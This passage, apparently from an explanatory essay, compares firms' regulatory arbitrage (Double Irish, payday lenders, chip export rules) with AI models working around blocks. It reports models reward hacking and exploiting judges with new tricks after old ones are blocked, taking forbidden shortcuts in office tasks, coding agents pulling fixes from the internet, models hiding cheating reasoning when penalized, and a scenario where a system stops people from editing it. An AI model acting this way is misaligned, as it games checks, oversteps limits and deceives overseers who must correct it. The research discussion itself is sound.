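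Lyu and colleagues then made the judge reject one trick and trained the model again. When they blocked the trick that had dominated before, the model began exploiting the judge 10 to 20 steps later and used a different trick. Blocking a trick that the judge often accepted but the model seldom used changed nothing. The predictions they recorded before training were right in three of these four runs.

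All the exploitation happened on hard problems, where the model rarely earned a reward honestly. According to Rogero, Thaman also found that models that don't cheat on standard tasks may cheat on harder versions. Similarly, banks with plenty of capital had little reason to issue trust-preferred securities.

If firms work the same way, a regulator trying to predict their next workaround should look at what they already do and what officials already accept. Ohio's payday lenders moved to existing lending licenses, and the Maltese version of the Double Irish depended on a treaty already in force. But the experiment used one small model and 14 known tricks, and the researchers had to include the tricks in the model's earlier training because it rarely produced them on its own.

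| Question | Simulated drug patent rules | Office tasks with the official route blocked | Alibaba's coding agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the rule block? | Each loophole the model had used | Finishing by the official procedure | Looking up the fix in the project's history |
| What result was sought? | A high score | A finished task | A working fix |
| What replaced the old route? | Similar plans in more compliant wording, and other ways to delay generics | A forbidden shortcut | Getting the fix from the internet |
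| How fast? | During 100 rounds of training | Within the same task | Later in training |
| How fully? | Scores peaked in round 12; the last round's pass rate was zero | About 12% | Unknown at first; almost nothing after the broader block |
| At what cost? | None outside the simulation | To users, broken rules | To the developers, a new block and checks by hand |

### Firms and AI systems compared

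Owners, managers and advisers can all shape what a company pursues. Liu and colleagues set their model's objective themselves, by assigning points to outcomes, so they did not have to infer it from behavior. This makes their experiment easier to interpret than a tax record, but it is a weaker parallel to a firm, because concern for its reputation can restrain a company and Liu's model had no reputation to protect. Commercial models are more like firms in having restraints, since their developers also train them to follow instructions and avoid harm.

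The way AI systems search for workarounds strengthens the parallel with firms. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many things and training makes the successful ones more common, much as competition does in Alchian's account of an industry. Lyu's model could not learn a trick that it never tried. The models in the office tasks tried the official procedure and then switched, as a single company does. AI researchers can separate these two processes more easily than economists can. If they stop training a model and it still finds a way around a block, selection during the test cannot explain it. Nobody can stop firms from entering and leaving an industry while a new rule takes effect.

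Lyu's main training runs took an average of 4.8 hours each on one graphics processor. In the Double Irish case, each move by advisers or governments took weeks or years. US limits on chip exports to China have changed at a similar pace. Nvidia designed chips to fit under the 2022 limits, the government tightened the limits in 2023, Nvidia designed another chip, and new licensing rules followed in 2025. An AI system could probably work through a series of rules much faster than firms have, which weakens the parallel between them.

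Cost matters in the same way. A bank has no reason to spend 60 cents a share on a new structure that saves 50. If AI cuts the cost to 10 cents, the bank gains 40 cents a share by switching, and a rule that used to deter it no longer does. By making these searches less expensive, AI could therefore make firms behave more like the models in these experiments.

Legislators have to persuade one another, announce a rule before it applies and face lobbying from the firms it covers. AI developers can read a model's attempts and change its environment the same day. They can also retrain the model, whereas a government cannot retrain a company to seek less profit. These differences favor the developers, which weakens the parallel and supports the LessWrong commenter's objection. But the advantage depends on the developers noticing the problem, and OpenAI took more than two months to do so. In Yudkowsky's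 example, this advantage also ends once the system can prevent people from editing it.

Punishment affects firms and AI systems in similar ways, which strengthens the parallel. A heavier penalty on a banned tax scheme does nothing to a firm that has moved to a legal one, and heavier penalties did little to reduce the loopholes in Liu's simulation. Punishment can also lead to concealment. Multinationals that had to publish their taxes by country put much of their profit under "Others". Some AI models write out their reasoning before they act. According to Rogero, when developers penalize these models for reasoning about cheating, they can learn to hide that reasoning and keep cheating. Instructions alone may do little. In tests by METR, an AI evaluation group, a model cheated in 80 percent of attempts at a task, with or without the instruction "Please do not cheat".

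A company's managers can weigh a possible fine or prison sentence before they act, but a penalty in training works by changing the model. It therefore affects only the kinds of behavior that come up in training and that the developers catch.

A tax scheme needs the cooperation of lawyers, accountants and executives, any of whom can refuse or talk to the press. An AI model has no such members, but the model itself can refuse. Liu and colleagues found that models often refused when asked directly for loopholes. When the researchers gave a model the same rules and asked for a high score, it almost never refused, and it flagged only 37 percent of its own loopholes when asked to review them. A tax adviser might likewise refuse to defeat the purpose of a law but agree to lower a client's costs. The parallel is weaker because copies of one model are likely to share the same blind spots, whereas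 a company's employees have different scruples.

Giving a model an acceptable alternative can make it less likely to work around a block. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues repeated some of the blocked tasks with the two Gemini models, which took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. When the models had an approved way to report that they were stuck, they took the shortcut in only 4 of 18. Reminding them of the policy worked equally well. The sample is small, but it suggests that some rerouting happens because models have no acceptable way to fail.

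### Firms as a model for misaligned AI

Some writers on AI use companies as a model of a misaligned system. A company needs revenue much as an animal needs food, they argue, so its pursuit of profit is built in, and it can do great harm without malice. Nineteenth-century businesses burned coal because it was useful, and nobody charged them for the smoke. These writers think similar remedies apply to companies and AI. Governments can require companies to write other goals into their charters or link executives' pay to something besides profit, and AI developers can broaden what they train for. They also note that companies resist such measures through lobbying and secrecy, and by improving whatever number the regulator checks. Most do not claim that firms and AI systems are equivalent.

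Others use the history of regulatory arbitrage to predict how AI will affect the law. Many rules work only because hiring lawyers to get around them costs too much, and AI could remove that protection. Liu and colleagues suggest that governments could use a model to look for loopholes in a draft law before it takes effect, and have legal experts check what it finds.

Skeptics can point to Yudkowsky's own reservation that law-abiding people are a poor analogy for an algorithm. Companies are made of people, who mostly understand what a law is for and sometimes care. Christiano's objection also applies to the comparison, although he did not aim it at firms. If developers can build systems that don't maximize an explicit objective, then the behavior of organizations that come close to maximizing profit is weak evidence about those systems. Training so far only partly supports this objection,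 because developers still reward models for scores and patch the exploits they find.

The comparison is weakest at the end of Yudkowsky's story, when nobody can correct the system anymore. Companies lobby against rules and sometimes win, but Apple could not stop Ireland from closing the Double Irish, and Pfizer gave up its merger two days after the Treasury changed a definition. Firms' behavior is therefore evidence about how a system behaves while people can still change the rules.
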